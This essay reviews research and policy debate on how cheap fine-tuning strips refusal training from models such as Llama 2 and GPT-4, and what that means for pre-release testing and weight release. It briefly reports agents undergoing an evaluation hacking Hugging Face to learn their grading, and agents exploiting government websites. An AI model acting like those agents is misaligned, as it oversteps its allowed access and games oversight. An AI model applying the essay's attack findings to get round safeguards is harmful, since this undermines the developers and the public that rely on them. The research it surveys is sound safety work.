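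Nathan Lambert estimated in *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, an October 2023 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, that developers use thousands of times less computation on safety than on pretraining. He argued that as long as this gap remains, other people will probably be able to undo the safety training. He thought it would be far more surprising if someone built safety into pretraining without making the model less helpful. Researchers have since tried to do so, but *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which proposes one such method, still calls genuinely deep alignment an open challenge.

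#### A thin layer over unchanged abilities

The attacked models kept their general ability, which suggests that a model's refusals are fairly separate from its knowledge. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed a specific version of this idea in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They argued that fine-tuning rarely deletes an ability. It usually adds a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper, that makes the ability seem changed or gone.

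They tested the hypothesis on models simple enough to inspect. In one experiment, they trained a small network to count how often certain letters occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only one of them. In some conditions, the fine-tuned network appeared to have lost the original skill, but deleting 5 to 15 of its neurons restored it. A simple classifier could also read the old answer from the network's intermediate calculations, so the network was still computing it.

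A second experiment used small language models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. They gave the same final training to a comparison model that had never seen a twist. Before this training, an automatic classifier detected a twist in 12% of the stories from two of the fine-tuned models and from the comparison model. After 30 training steps, the fine-tuned models had reached 44% and 56%, and the comparison model 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 81% and 69%, against 44%. The fine-tuned models improved faster because they still had some ability to write twists, which the comparison model had to learn.

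A counting network is very different from Llama 2, and a ban on plot twists is simpler than a safety policy. The wrappers were also clearest when each fine-tuning step changed the weights only a little. Larger steps sometimes altered the underlying calculation. Still, the hypothesis fits Lermen and colleagues' belief that Llama 2 could already produce the harmful answers and their fine-tuning merely brought them out.

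In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored every weight in the 7- and 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat models by how much it mattered for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks. About 3% of the weights mattered mainly for refusing. Disabling them raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from 0 to more than 90%, and ordinary performance stayed mostly intact.

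Wei and colleagues next froze those few weights so that fine-tuning could not change them, but this protected the model only against very light fine-tuning. If refusals depended entirely on those weights, freezing them should have protected it against heavier fine-tuning too. They concluded that fine-tuning may open new pathways around the original safety mechanism instead of dismantling it. Describing safety training as a removable wrapper is therefore at best incomplete. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, similarly argues that this whole line of work suggests some refusal behavior is modular in the models tested, but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter attached at the end.

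#### The first few words of an answer

A different explanation concerns where in an answer safety training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models one token at a time. (Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5.) They measured the gap between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

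$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where P(v) is the probability that the chat model gives to token v as the next one and Q(v) the probability from the base model. The result is 0 if the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. On harmful answers, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Beyond the opening, the chat model would continue a harmful text much as the base model would.

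This is enough to make a model look safe, because a model's probability of writing a whole harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\times p(h_2\mid x,h_1)\times p(h_3\mid x,h_1,h_2)\times\cdots$$

A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the first is close to zero, the whole reply's probability is too. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusals. When the researchers forced the base model to begin with a refusal phrase, its harmfulness rate dropped from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned in pretraining that a text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

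Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model more than to open with a refusal. The example refusals that people write do not start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model receives scores only for answers it writes itself. Once nearly all of those open with a refusal, it gets almost no feedback on what it would do after a different opening.

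The same concentration helps explain why the attacks work so quickly. Fine-tuning minimizes a sum over the example tokens, in which a token the model gives a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 and one it gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7. The improbable tokens in a harmful example are the opening ones, so they produce the strongest corrections. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

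They then tested the explanation by limiting how far training could move the probabilities of the first five tokens. Harmful examples that raised the rate to 88.9% under ordinary training raised it to only 4.6% under this limit. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, but it does not protect released weights, since an attacker can use ordinary training. The researchers also trained a version of Llama 2 to return to a refusal after an answer had started badly. That version held up better under harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still break its safety training.

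Later studies have refined this account. Shallowness depends partly on how a developer trains the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training material made the model's suppression of unsafe tokens about three times as strong overall, and 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has mostly faded. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found internal signals that distinguish harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. A model that continues writing harmful text may therefore still be computing the information it would need to stop.

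#### A pull back toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attributed the fragility to the quantity of data. They treated a language model as a program that compresses its training data, and derived how its fit to each dataset changes when someone adds a small new one. For a pretraining set of size |D₁| and a much smaller safety set of size |D₂|, the changes in fit, Δ₁ and Δ₂, follow roughly

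$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the safety set, further training disturbs the model's fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues called this property elasticity and compared it to two springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches more.

Ji and colleagues found in experiments on Llama 2 7B and the smaller Gemma 2B that models trained on more safe examples lost their safety faster when first trained on unsafe ones, after which the decline leveled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. That trend is unwelcome if it continues, but the largest model in the size comparison had only 7 billion weights. Their derivation also assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after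 another. Ji and colleagues acknowledged that they had relied on an assumption about how the data is distributed and had not tested elasticity over full pretraining and safety training.

A return to pretrained behavior cannot fully explain these results, because the attacked model complied with more harmful requests than the base model did. On the same 330 requests, Qi, Panda and colleagues measured a harmfulness rate of 68.6% for the base version of Llama 2 7B and 88.9% for the chat version after harmful fine-tuning. The likely reason is the one Yang and colleagues gave for attacking chat models: a base model follows instructions poorly, while a chat model still follows them well after it loses its refusals. Models can also revert to safe behavior. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds on findings that developers can restore a maliciously fine-tuned model as rapidly as an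 attack compromises it.

#### Harmless data

The effect of harmless fine-tuning data is harder to explain, because nothing in the data rewards a harmful answer. Many researchers blame particular examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* describes a prominent line of work that attributes the effect to a few unusual examples, which push the weights in directions that conflict with safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) connects this to elasticity, and hypothesizes that the examples furthest from what the safety-trained model would have written most strongly trigger the return toward pretraining.

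*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that removing the training examples that damage safety can fail to protect it. The first steps of training on an unrelated task may not move the weights in the directions that matter for safety, but the training path curves and can carry them in those directions later. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also gives a geometric explanation, but presents its mechanism as distinct from those in earlier work.

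## The argument that a test of the shipped model does not cover its modified versions

The measured results were enough to support the critics' argument against pre-release evaluation, even though researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning removes safety training so easily. Meta had tested Llama 2 at length before releasing it in July 2023, and by October other people had fine-tuned it to refuse almost nothing.

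### The argument in five steps

1. A test of a model describes one particular set of weights.
2. Other people can change those weights cheaply, either on their own machines or through a hosted fine-tuning service.
3. The change can reverse the property that the developer tested, such as the model's tendency to refuse.
4. A developer that has released weights cannot recall them.
5. A good test result therefore puts no upper limit on the harm that could follow from release.

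Step 1 follows from what a test is, and the experiments on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 established steps 2 and 3 for refusals. The evidence for step 4 predates those experiments. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in a June 2023 letter to Meta that it was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (quoted in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Hawley's office, 2023).

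A developer also cannot repair copies of a model that other people hold. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. People who exploit a flaw have a strong reason to keep the old copy. The weights of a large model usually fit in less than 256 gigabytes, so users can share them easily and without leaving a trace.

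### A floor under the risk, not a ceiling

The argument is easier to examine in symbols. Let M be the shipped model and h(M) the harm it does when people send it harmful requests. A rough stand-in for h is the share of those requests that the model answers. Let c be a budget, and let R(M, c) be the set of all versions that someone could make from M for c or less. The developer's test measures h(M). The worst outcome of release at that budget is

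$$H_c(M)=\max_{M'\in R(M,c)} h(M')$$

Leaving a model alone costs nothing, so M itself belongs to the set, and it follows that

$$h(M)\le H_c(M)$$

If the shipped model does badly on a test, its worst version must be at least that bad, and the developer can decide on that basis to hold the model back. But the test doesn't show how much worse a modified version could be, so a good result shows only that the shipped version behaves well.

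The figures that Lermen and colleagues reported for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 show how wide the gap can be. The original chat model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%) and answered the other 39, so h(M) is 5.0%. For less than $200 they made a version that refused only 5 (0.6%). One example is enough to establish a minimum for the worst case:

$$H_{\$200}(M)\ \ge\ \frac{778}{783}\approx 99.4\%$$

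Anyone who used the 5% to predict how the released weights would behave after others modified them was therefore wrong by 94 percentage points. A more skilled attacker could not have widened the gap much, because h cannot exceed 100%.

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the chat models that started out safest ended up no safer than the rest after fine-tuning. This gives developers little reason to expect that a better score on the shipped model predicts a better worst case.

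The worst case is the right quantity for a determined attacker, who will pick the most compliant version available. It exaggerates the effect on everyone else, because most people never modify a model. If u(M′) is the share of all harmful requests that people send to version M′, the share that gets an answer is

$$\sum_{M'\in R(M,c)} u(M')\,h(M')$$

Suppose that only two versions of Llama 2 existed, the original and the one that Lermen and colleagues modified. If 1% of harmful requests went to the modified version, the two models together would answer 5.9% of all harmful requests, close to what the test of the original suggests. If half went to the modified version, they would answer 52%. No test before release can measure that share, because it depends on what people do after release. The share is also likely to be highest for the requests that matter most, since someone with a serious harmful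 purpose has the strongest reason to look for a version that complies.

The released weights stay the same, but the set R(M, c) grows as methods improve, so a budget that is too small today may be large enough next year. The cost fell from just under $200 to the $2.50 of *Badllama 3* in less than a year. Lermen and his co-authors had concluded in October 2023 that, because release is permanent, a safe released model would have to withstand every method that anyone invents later.

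### Licenses, hosted services and too many versions

Qi and colleagues applied the argument to the legislation then under discussion. They wrote that policymakers had mostly been thinking about frontier models that adversaries could not modify. In their view, this assumption might hold for GPT-4, but it no longer held for GPT-3.5 or the largest Llama 2. Experiments later that fall confirmed that adversaries could modify the largest Llama 2, which Qi and colleagues had not tested, and showed that they could modify GPT-4 too.

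Qi and colleagues concluded that developers' investment in making models respond safely was "largely moot" unless they also addressed the fine-tuning stage. They said regulation had to account for this, and gave Senator Blumenthal's framework, which included licenses and pre-deployment testing, as an example. In their view, fine-tuning fundamentally changes how people can and will use a model.

They did not propose to abandon testing. They suggested, among other things, that the license for released weights require anyone who fine-tunes the model to run safety checks before publishing the result, though they admitted that such terms are hard to enforce against adversaries. They also noted that if a customer removes the safeguards and then causes harm, the fine-tuning may break the causal link to the original developer, at least where the original model could not have served the same purpose.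 The company that ran the test might then have no legal responsibility for the harm.

In January 2024, Peter Henderson and the rest of the same team restated their case to policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). OpenAI had taken the position that a model like GPT-3.5 is not high-risk if its provider prohibits high-risk uses, periodically assesses the potential for misuse and takes reasonable precautions. The team replied that fine-tuning services are fundamentally at odds with the guardrails on which this position depends. By then OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered such services or had announced plans to.

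They concluded that a hosted model that users can fine-tune is much closer in risk to a released model than the usual distinction between "closed" and "open" models implies. Policymakers should therefore put less weight on that distinction and more on overseeing how people use models.

If testing the shipped version is not enough, regulators could require a test of every modified version. In December 2023, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues explained in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* why this would be difficult. Unlike Qi and colleagues, they worried mainly about people using fine-tuning to give a model new abilities, and they described two trends that would let more people do this.

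One trend is that fine-tuning is getting cheaper. For example, combining low-rank adaptation with a method that stores the weights less precisely had cut the memory needed by a factor of 15. The other trend is that people can increasingly share the cost, either by training one model across many computers with slow connections between them or by fine-tuning separate copies and merging them. Researchers had already merged a model trained on a language with a model trained on a task, and the result could perform the task in that language. Chan and colleagues called merging on a larger scale highly speculative, but they expected some of the models groups produced in these ways to be capable enough to need testing for dangerous abilities.

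Chan and colleagues accepted that these extra models would add no hazard if someone could reliably evaluate all of them before deployment, but they doubted that anyone could. Evaluation methods were still unreliable, and a thorough test might need experts from many fields working for a long time. It would be hard to make scattered developers, some of them anonymous, pay for such tests. A dedicated organization could take over the work, but it might not keep up with "a potential profusion of models to test."

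If 1,000 people each spend $200 to make a modified version, they spend $200,000 in total, but evaluating every version at $10,000 each would cost $10 million. A regulator could reduce the number of evaluations by testing only models above some level of ability or computing power, and Chan and colleagues noted that the size of the problem depends on where that threshold lies. But a threshold set by computing power works poorly for refusals, because removing them takes almost no computation. Chan and colleagues also thought automated tests might eventually help.

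### Keeping the weights back

A developer can withhold the weights if it cannot rely on the test of its own version and cannot test everyone else's modified versions. Critics of Meta were pressing for this before the October papers appeared.

On September 13, 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators held a closed meeting on AI with technology executives, researchers and advocates. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, reported broad support for independent assessments of AI systems. Released weights were more contentious. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, told the room that his team had removed the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald. He said the modified model had then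 given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet, according to two people familiar with the meeting. Five days after the meeting, Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin described on their podcast what it was like to criticize Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg, in the Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023).

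Harris had claimed that outsiders could remove the model's safety controls and that the model would then give dangerous instructions. Zuckerberg's reported reply disputed only the importance of the second claim. The October papers soon confirmed the first, showing that the controls could be removed for a quarter of the price. Harris's demonstration did not establish whether the instructions would have worked or would have helped anyone more than a web search.

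Zuckerberg gave a fuller defense in his prepared speech, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023). He said Meta could select the training data, have people inside and outside the company red-team the models, and fine-tune them for safety. Cloud companies would add further filters to the systems that "most people will actually use." Zuckerberg was describing the average across all users, while Harris was describing the worst case, so both could be right. The cloud companies' filters do not restrain someone who runs the weights on a private machine. Zuckerberg also said that Meta did not release everything and would reconsider its approach if its systems came close to superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that open release was fine for some models but perhaps not for some future ones, and that developers needed to evaluate them as they went.

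Seger and colleagues made the most detailed case for withholding some model weights. They argued that a model that behaves safely under restricted access may not stay safe after public release, because users can disable its safeguards and fine-tune it without oversight. They also argued that publishing one model's weights can make other companies' products less safe, a harm that the formula above leaves out. Researchers had used released models to develop attacks that also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

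Their recommendation was still limited. They wrote that open release had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, and that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to create the most extreme risks. They expected some models to become that capable in the near future, and said developers should not release those openly, at least at first. In the meantime, developers could release a model in stages or give researchers and auditors supervised access, and publish the weights later if society became better able to cope with the risks.

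In October 2023, Lermen and his co-authors urged Meta to reconsider releasing its powerful models, arguing that a developer that cannot limit a model's behavior has to limit its distribution. In their 2024 revision, they more modestly recommended that developers evaluate the risks from fine-tuning before deciding whether to release weights. They also acknowledged that public access makes some kinds of research possible.

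The five steps alone do not justify withholding a model, because they show only that a good test result leaves the worst case unknown, and the worst case may be mild. A chatbot that could only write limericks would be harmless with or without refusals. A decision against release also requires reason to think that the model could do serious damage if it complied with harmful requests. Seger and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues both supplied this premise by pointing to future models.

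### Tests of refusal and tests of ability

Because the case for withholding depends on what a model can do, it matters that the experiments reversed the models' refusals and left their abilities nearly unchanged. A simple formula separates the two. Let w be the share of harmful requests that a model is willing to answer, and a the share of its answers that would really help someone do harm. Then

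$$h = w\times a$$

The formula assumes that the model is as capable on the requests it refuses as on those it answers. In the Llama 2 example, the modification raised w from 5.0% to 99.4% and hardly changed the model's general ability. If 2% of the model's answers would really help, the modification would have raised h from 0.1% to about 2%, a twentyfold increase. But h could not have risen above 2%, because w cannot exceed 100%.

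A refusal test measures w, which an attacker can raise almost to its maximum for a few dollars. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures something closer to a. If it shows convincingly that a model cannot give meaningful help with a weapon, removing the model's refusals will not change that. Step 3 of the argument is therefore well supported for refusals but much less so for abilities. The fine-tuning results do not affect the part of Shevlane and colleagues' proposed rule that judges a model's abilities on the assumption that someone will misuse it. They do undermine the part that lets a developer release a dangerous model because it behaved well in testing, at least when other people can change the weights.

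The argument also applies in part to capability tests. A chat model that declines to answer will score poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has it, so testers have to get past the refusals to measure that knowledge. Fine-tuning can also add abilities, though Seger and colleagues judged this harder than removing certain safeguards because it takes a suitable dataset as well as computing power and technical skill. Chan and colleagues cited research in which connecting a model to tools and other software had considerably improved its abilities at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

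A capability test of the shipped model is therefore a reasonable guide to what a poor or unskilled attacker could get out of it, but a less reliable guide for a well-funded one. The value of a rises slowly as the budget c grows, while w jumps to nearly 100% at once. An evaluator can allow for a slow rise with a safety margin, but no margin would have helped with Llama 2's refusals.

### Models that a host can test again or withdraw

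Step 4 holds only for released weights. A company that hosts fine-tuning can test each modified version before the customer uses it, and can withdraw it afterward. Qi and colleagues recommended auditing fine-tuned models with an automated set of harmful requests and not deploying those that fail. They considered this straightforward for a host to enforce. A developer that releases weights can only write the requirement into a license and hope that people comply.

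For a hosted service, the argument is thus an objection to testing only once. The host can close most of the gap by measuring h(M′) for the version the customer will use, though an ordinary test can miss a hidden modification like the one Qi and colleagues built into GPT-3.5. If the host misses a bad version, it can still withdraw it later, which limits how long the harm lasts.

Stanford HAI's brief described circumventing a closed model's guardrails as just as easy and affordable as circumventing an open model's. That was fair for the October experiments, but it is too strong as a general rule because it depended on what OpenAI had chosen to check at the time. The stricter filter that Pelrine and colleagues later encountered on GPT-4 blocked at least the openly harmful data. OpenAI could also keep tightening its checks for every customer, while Meta could not add checks to copies of Llama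 2 that people had already downloaded.

The advantage lasts only as long as the host keeps the weights secure. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent, and the first LLaMA model leaked quickly. Outsiders can modify a stolen model just as they can a released one, but the developer may have tested it on the assumption that nobody outside the company could ever change it.

### The base models that Meta had already released

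The attacks on Llama 2 looked dramatic partly because researchers started with a chat model that refused nearly all harmful requests, then removed nearly all of those refusals. But anyone who wanted a Llama 2 without refusals could start from the base versions, which Meta had published at the same time.

Models without refusals had been available even earlier. In their June letter, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) compared the leaked LLaMA with ChatGPT. ChatGPT declined to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son in need of money. LLaMA wrote the note, and also produced answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism, without needing to be fine-tuned first.

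The size of the effect therefore depends on which model the attacked one is compared with. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured harmfulness rates for the smallest Llama 2, and the attacked chat model's rate was 87 percentage points higher than the original chat model's but only 20 points higher than the base model's.

Even those 20 points may overstate what the chat weights added, because an attacker can fine-tune the base model too. If B is the base model, and both sets of weights are public, the chat model raises the worst case by

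$$\max\big(H_c(M),\,H_c(B)\big)-H_c(B)$$

The chat version gives an attacker no advantage if the same budget can make the base model equally harmful. Gade and colleagues compared their model with a ready-made Llama 2 without safeguards, and the comparison suggests that other developers had come fairly close to doing this. The chat version mainly offered an attacker Meta's work on making it follow instructions well.

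This is a good reason to doubt that the fine-tuning attacks made Llama 2 much more dangerous than it already was. It does not make the refusal test a better guide to the risk of release. If anything, it means that a test of the chat model did not cover everything Meta itself had published, even before outsiders changed any weights. A developer that releases both a chat model and its base model would learn more about the risk by examining what the base model can do.

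The objection also depends on the base model being public. OpenAI did not offer the public a base version of GPT-4, so its customers had no ready-made version without refusals. Outsiders would also lack one if a developer published only the weights of its chat model. In those cases, the refusals block outsiders from using some of the model's capabilities, and an attacker who removes them gains access that was not available before.

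## The case for regulating uses instead of models

Other critics argued more broadly that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself by testing it, training it or limiting who may have it, and that the law should govern what people do with it.

### A tool that can do almost anything

Jeremy Howard made this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), three months before the October papers. It began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop fine-tuning for language models, so he knew how easily further training changes them.

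Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that a pen's owner will never write a blackmail note, or that a model that will attempt nearly any task will never be misused. A developer can rule out misuse only by withholding the model itself and offering a narrow service such as ChatGPT. Howard feared that this restriction could do more harm than the misuse it prevented. A few companies would hold the full model while everyone else used a restricted version, and anyone who wanted the same power would have a strong reason to steal the weights or spend about $100 million training their own model.

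Howard mentioned fine-tuning only in passing. He said that if a regulator approved a company's closed model, an open model trained in exactly the same way on the same data still could not offer the same safety guarantee, because anyone could fine-tune it on new data for new tasks. The October experiments later measured how much such fine-tuning affects refusals. Seger and colleagues saw the fact that anyone can fine-tune an open model as a reason to withhold the most capable models, but Howard wanted developers to publish them so that many more experts could find and counter threats.

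He thought regulation should work as most law does, by holding people liable for what they do with a tool. He also wanted people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and wanted safety checks before certain kinds of connection. He thought governments should consider securing the equipment an attacker would need. If a benchtop DNA printer turned out to be dangerous, securing every such printer would be a big job, but much smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

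This argument is weakest where it concludes that testing is pointless because it cannot guarantee safety. Drug testing keeps many dangerous drugs off the market, even though some people abuse the approved ones. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the terms of release to reflect the risks that an assessment found, which does not require a guarantee. Howard's argument needed evidence that safeguards inside a model do little to reduce misuse. The fine-tuning papers later provided that evidence for refusals in released models, but not for dangerous abilities, which a developer can test for before release. Liability also has limits, because it applies after the harm and deters only people who expect to be caught.

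### Releasing weights and deploying a system

A year later, in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard refined his distinction by defining release as giving the weights and code to someone else, and deployment as building and running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI deploys its main models without releasing them, so a rule about release mostly burdens developers like Meta. Howard recommended that SB 1047, a California bill on large models, cover only deployment. He argued that if developers had to show a model was safe before releasing it, they could never release one, because other people can quickly modify it for any purpose.

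His example was Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model that gave the Chinese government's answers to questions about Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time to produce a version called Dolphin, which described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status and gave details of forced indoctrination and abuse in the camps. The bill's sponsor had proposed to free the original developer from liability only if a modification used more than 25% of the original computation, roughly 800 times Dolphin's share. The original developer would therefore have been responsible for behavior it had trained the model to avoid. The case also shows that undoing a developer's training can be good, at least for users who want uncensored answers.

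A deployed system is easier to test than a set of weights because it has a definite purpose and may include filters and human oversight. Testing it also covers what people will use. But a criminal who runs a modified model on a private machine has also deployed a system, and will not submit it for testing. Howard acknowledged that other developers could always remove the safeguards from open software, and that this kind of regulation can only define which behavior is illegal. He also stressed that releasing weights causes no direct harm, since they are only numbers until someone uses them. But governments restrict the sale of explosives, which are also harmless until someone uses them, because it is easier to control who buys them than what buyers do later. Once developers release weights, they can no longer limit who has them.

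Howard's definition of deployment includes use inside the developer's own company, and even a test during training if it connects the model to outside systems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. That was a deployment by Howard's definition, so a rule about deployment would also govern some pre-release testing.

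In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) take a position close to Howard's. They are responding to a different incident, in which Anthropic's agents exploited flaws in government websites. They consider hard guarantees from the technology practically impossible, and call for legislation on how people use AI, combined with monitoring by the companies.

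### What safety training is good for

In December 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor and the philosopher Lazar published *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, a more detailed account of where safety training works. They made three claims about "model alignment," by which they mainly meant training with human feedback.

They first claimed that safety training had largely stopped chatbots from producing offensive text for people who had not asked for it. GPT-3 was already good enough for many of ChatGPT's later uses, but it tended to repeat stereotypes from its training data in response to innocent prompts. A couple of weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta had to withdraw its model Galactica within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. People could still get harmful text out of ChatGPT, but only if they tried to.

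Narayanan and colleagues' second claim was that such training is "pointless" against an attacker who can program or has a little money to spend. In two sentences that relied on the fine-tuning results, they wrote that a scammer or a terrorist group could pay someone to fine-tune the alignment out of an open model, and that recent research suggested this was possible with closed models too. Qi and colleagues had published such results in October, and Zhan and colleagues in November.

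The other arguments for this claim do not depend on those experiments. A government can train its own model. Other developers had already published open models without refusals, and these would stay in circulation even if every country banned new releases. Narayanan and colleagues considered them more than sufficient for disinformation and scams, which do not require the best models. The fine-tuning results therefore matter most for closed models, where an attacker has no ready-made alternative. "Pointless" is too strong for closed models, because the company running the service can screen training data, test modified versions and withdraw them.

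Their third claim concerned casual misuse, such as a teenager generating dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. These users rely on a finished product and don't have the time or skill to modify a model. The company behind the product can limit its settings, scan for known tricks and block offending users. These defenses don't have to be perfect, and safety training strengthens them by making misuse harder.

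On this account, a regulator who sees a high refusal rate before release learns something useful about how a chatbot will treat the public, but almost nothing about what a determined attacker could do with it. Narayanan and colleagues advised against relying on model alignment to prevent catastrophe until researchers make fundamental breakthroughs.

### An email the model cannot judge

Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in March 2024 with *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (since renamed AI as Normal Technology). Their new argument would hold even if nobody could remove a model's safety training.

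Their main example was phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and ask the recipient to click. The malicious part is in the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A request for such an email can look exactly like one from an honest project manager, so a model can't refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones.

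Suppose 100,000 people ask a model for a persuasive email, and 100 of them are phishers whose requests look like everyone else's. A model that declines 90% of the requests will stop 90 phishers and turn away 89,910 other people. Better training cannot improve that ratio, because the requests contain nothing that identifies the phishers. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can do better because they check the link itself.

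Narayanan and Kapoor found the same problem in disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterward, so a model that never wrote a false sentence could still help a disinformation campaign. They cited research that found true but misleading content on social media had increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content had.

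This argument is strongest when a model processes one request at a time. A company that hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from the same account, and may be able to match them to an attack that has already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this much easier than building the judgment into the model, and counted it as a possible safety advantage of closed models. They wanted everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, but nobody can monitor a person who runs released weights at home.

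### Testing as a warning to defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that red-teamers testing a model before release should stop asking whether anyone can misuse it, because the answer is always yes. They wanted testers to find out instead what new attacks the best models make possible, so that other people can prepare. If a model could carry out a whole cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the evidence, the companies and agencies that defend computer networks would need to know early.

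A warning that an attack is possible remains more reliable after fine-tuning than a refusal rate does, because an attack that testers have shown to be possible stays possible however anyone later changes the weights.

The proposal also changes who should do the testing. A developer that finds its model giving a dangerous answer can train the model to refuse and avoid bad press. But if the developer builds the best hacking system it can and finds that the system works, it may have no way to prevent that use. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model people could use for attacks, so it is better off not finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted third parties to lead the work, though they warned that outside groups can also be biased. They also wanted evaluators to measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do.

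### Where the model is the right place to intervene

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that Narayanan and Kapoor had made important points and some incorrect ones. He thought some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He added that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

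The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and copyrighted text that a model has memorized. They first listed nonconsensual intimate images as well, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model cannot verify consent, so it can only refuse to make any intimate images. They still thought many developers were right to do this, but that refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

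It may be more useful to ask whether a harmful project includes a step that is both necessary and recognizable than to ask whether safety is a property of models. Phishing has no such step that is visible to the model. Biological weapons are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping. But a model could refuse only the most specific requests with little effect on other biologists' work. This would not stop every attacker, but it could make an attack harder.

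A hosted model's refusal at that step may hold, but fine-tuning can remove it once the weights are released. A developer would then need a safeguard that does not depend on the model refusing, such as leaving the relevant knowledge out of the training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, recommends combining limits on training data, changes to the weights and filters around the finished system, because each typically fails in certain ways when used alone. It also lists two unsolved problems that support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Much knowledge has both good and bad uses, and models can combine what they have learned in new ways.

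### Resilience, and how quickly it can come

Narayanan and Kapoor later became more pessimistic about safeguards inside models. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that refusals are inherently brittle and that this probably can't be fixed. A model could judge requests better if it knew more about the user, but giving it a lot of personal data would create new security risks.

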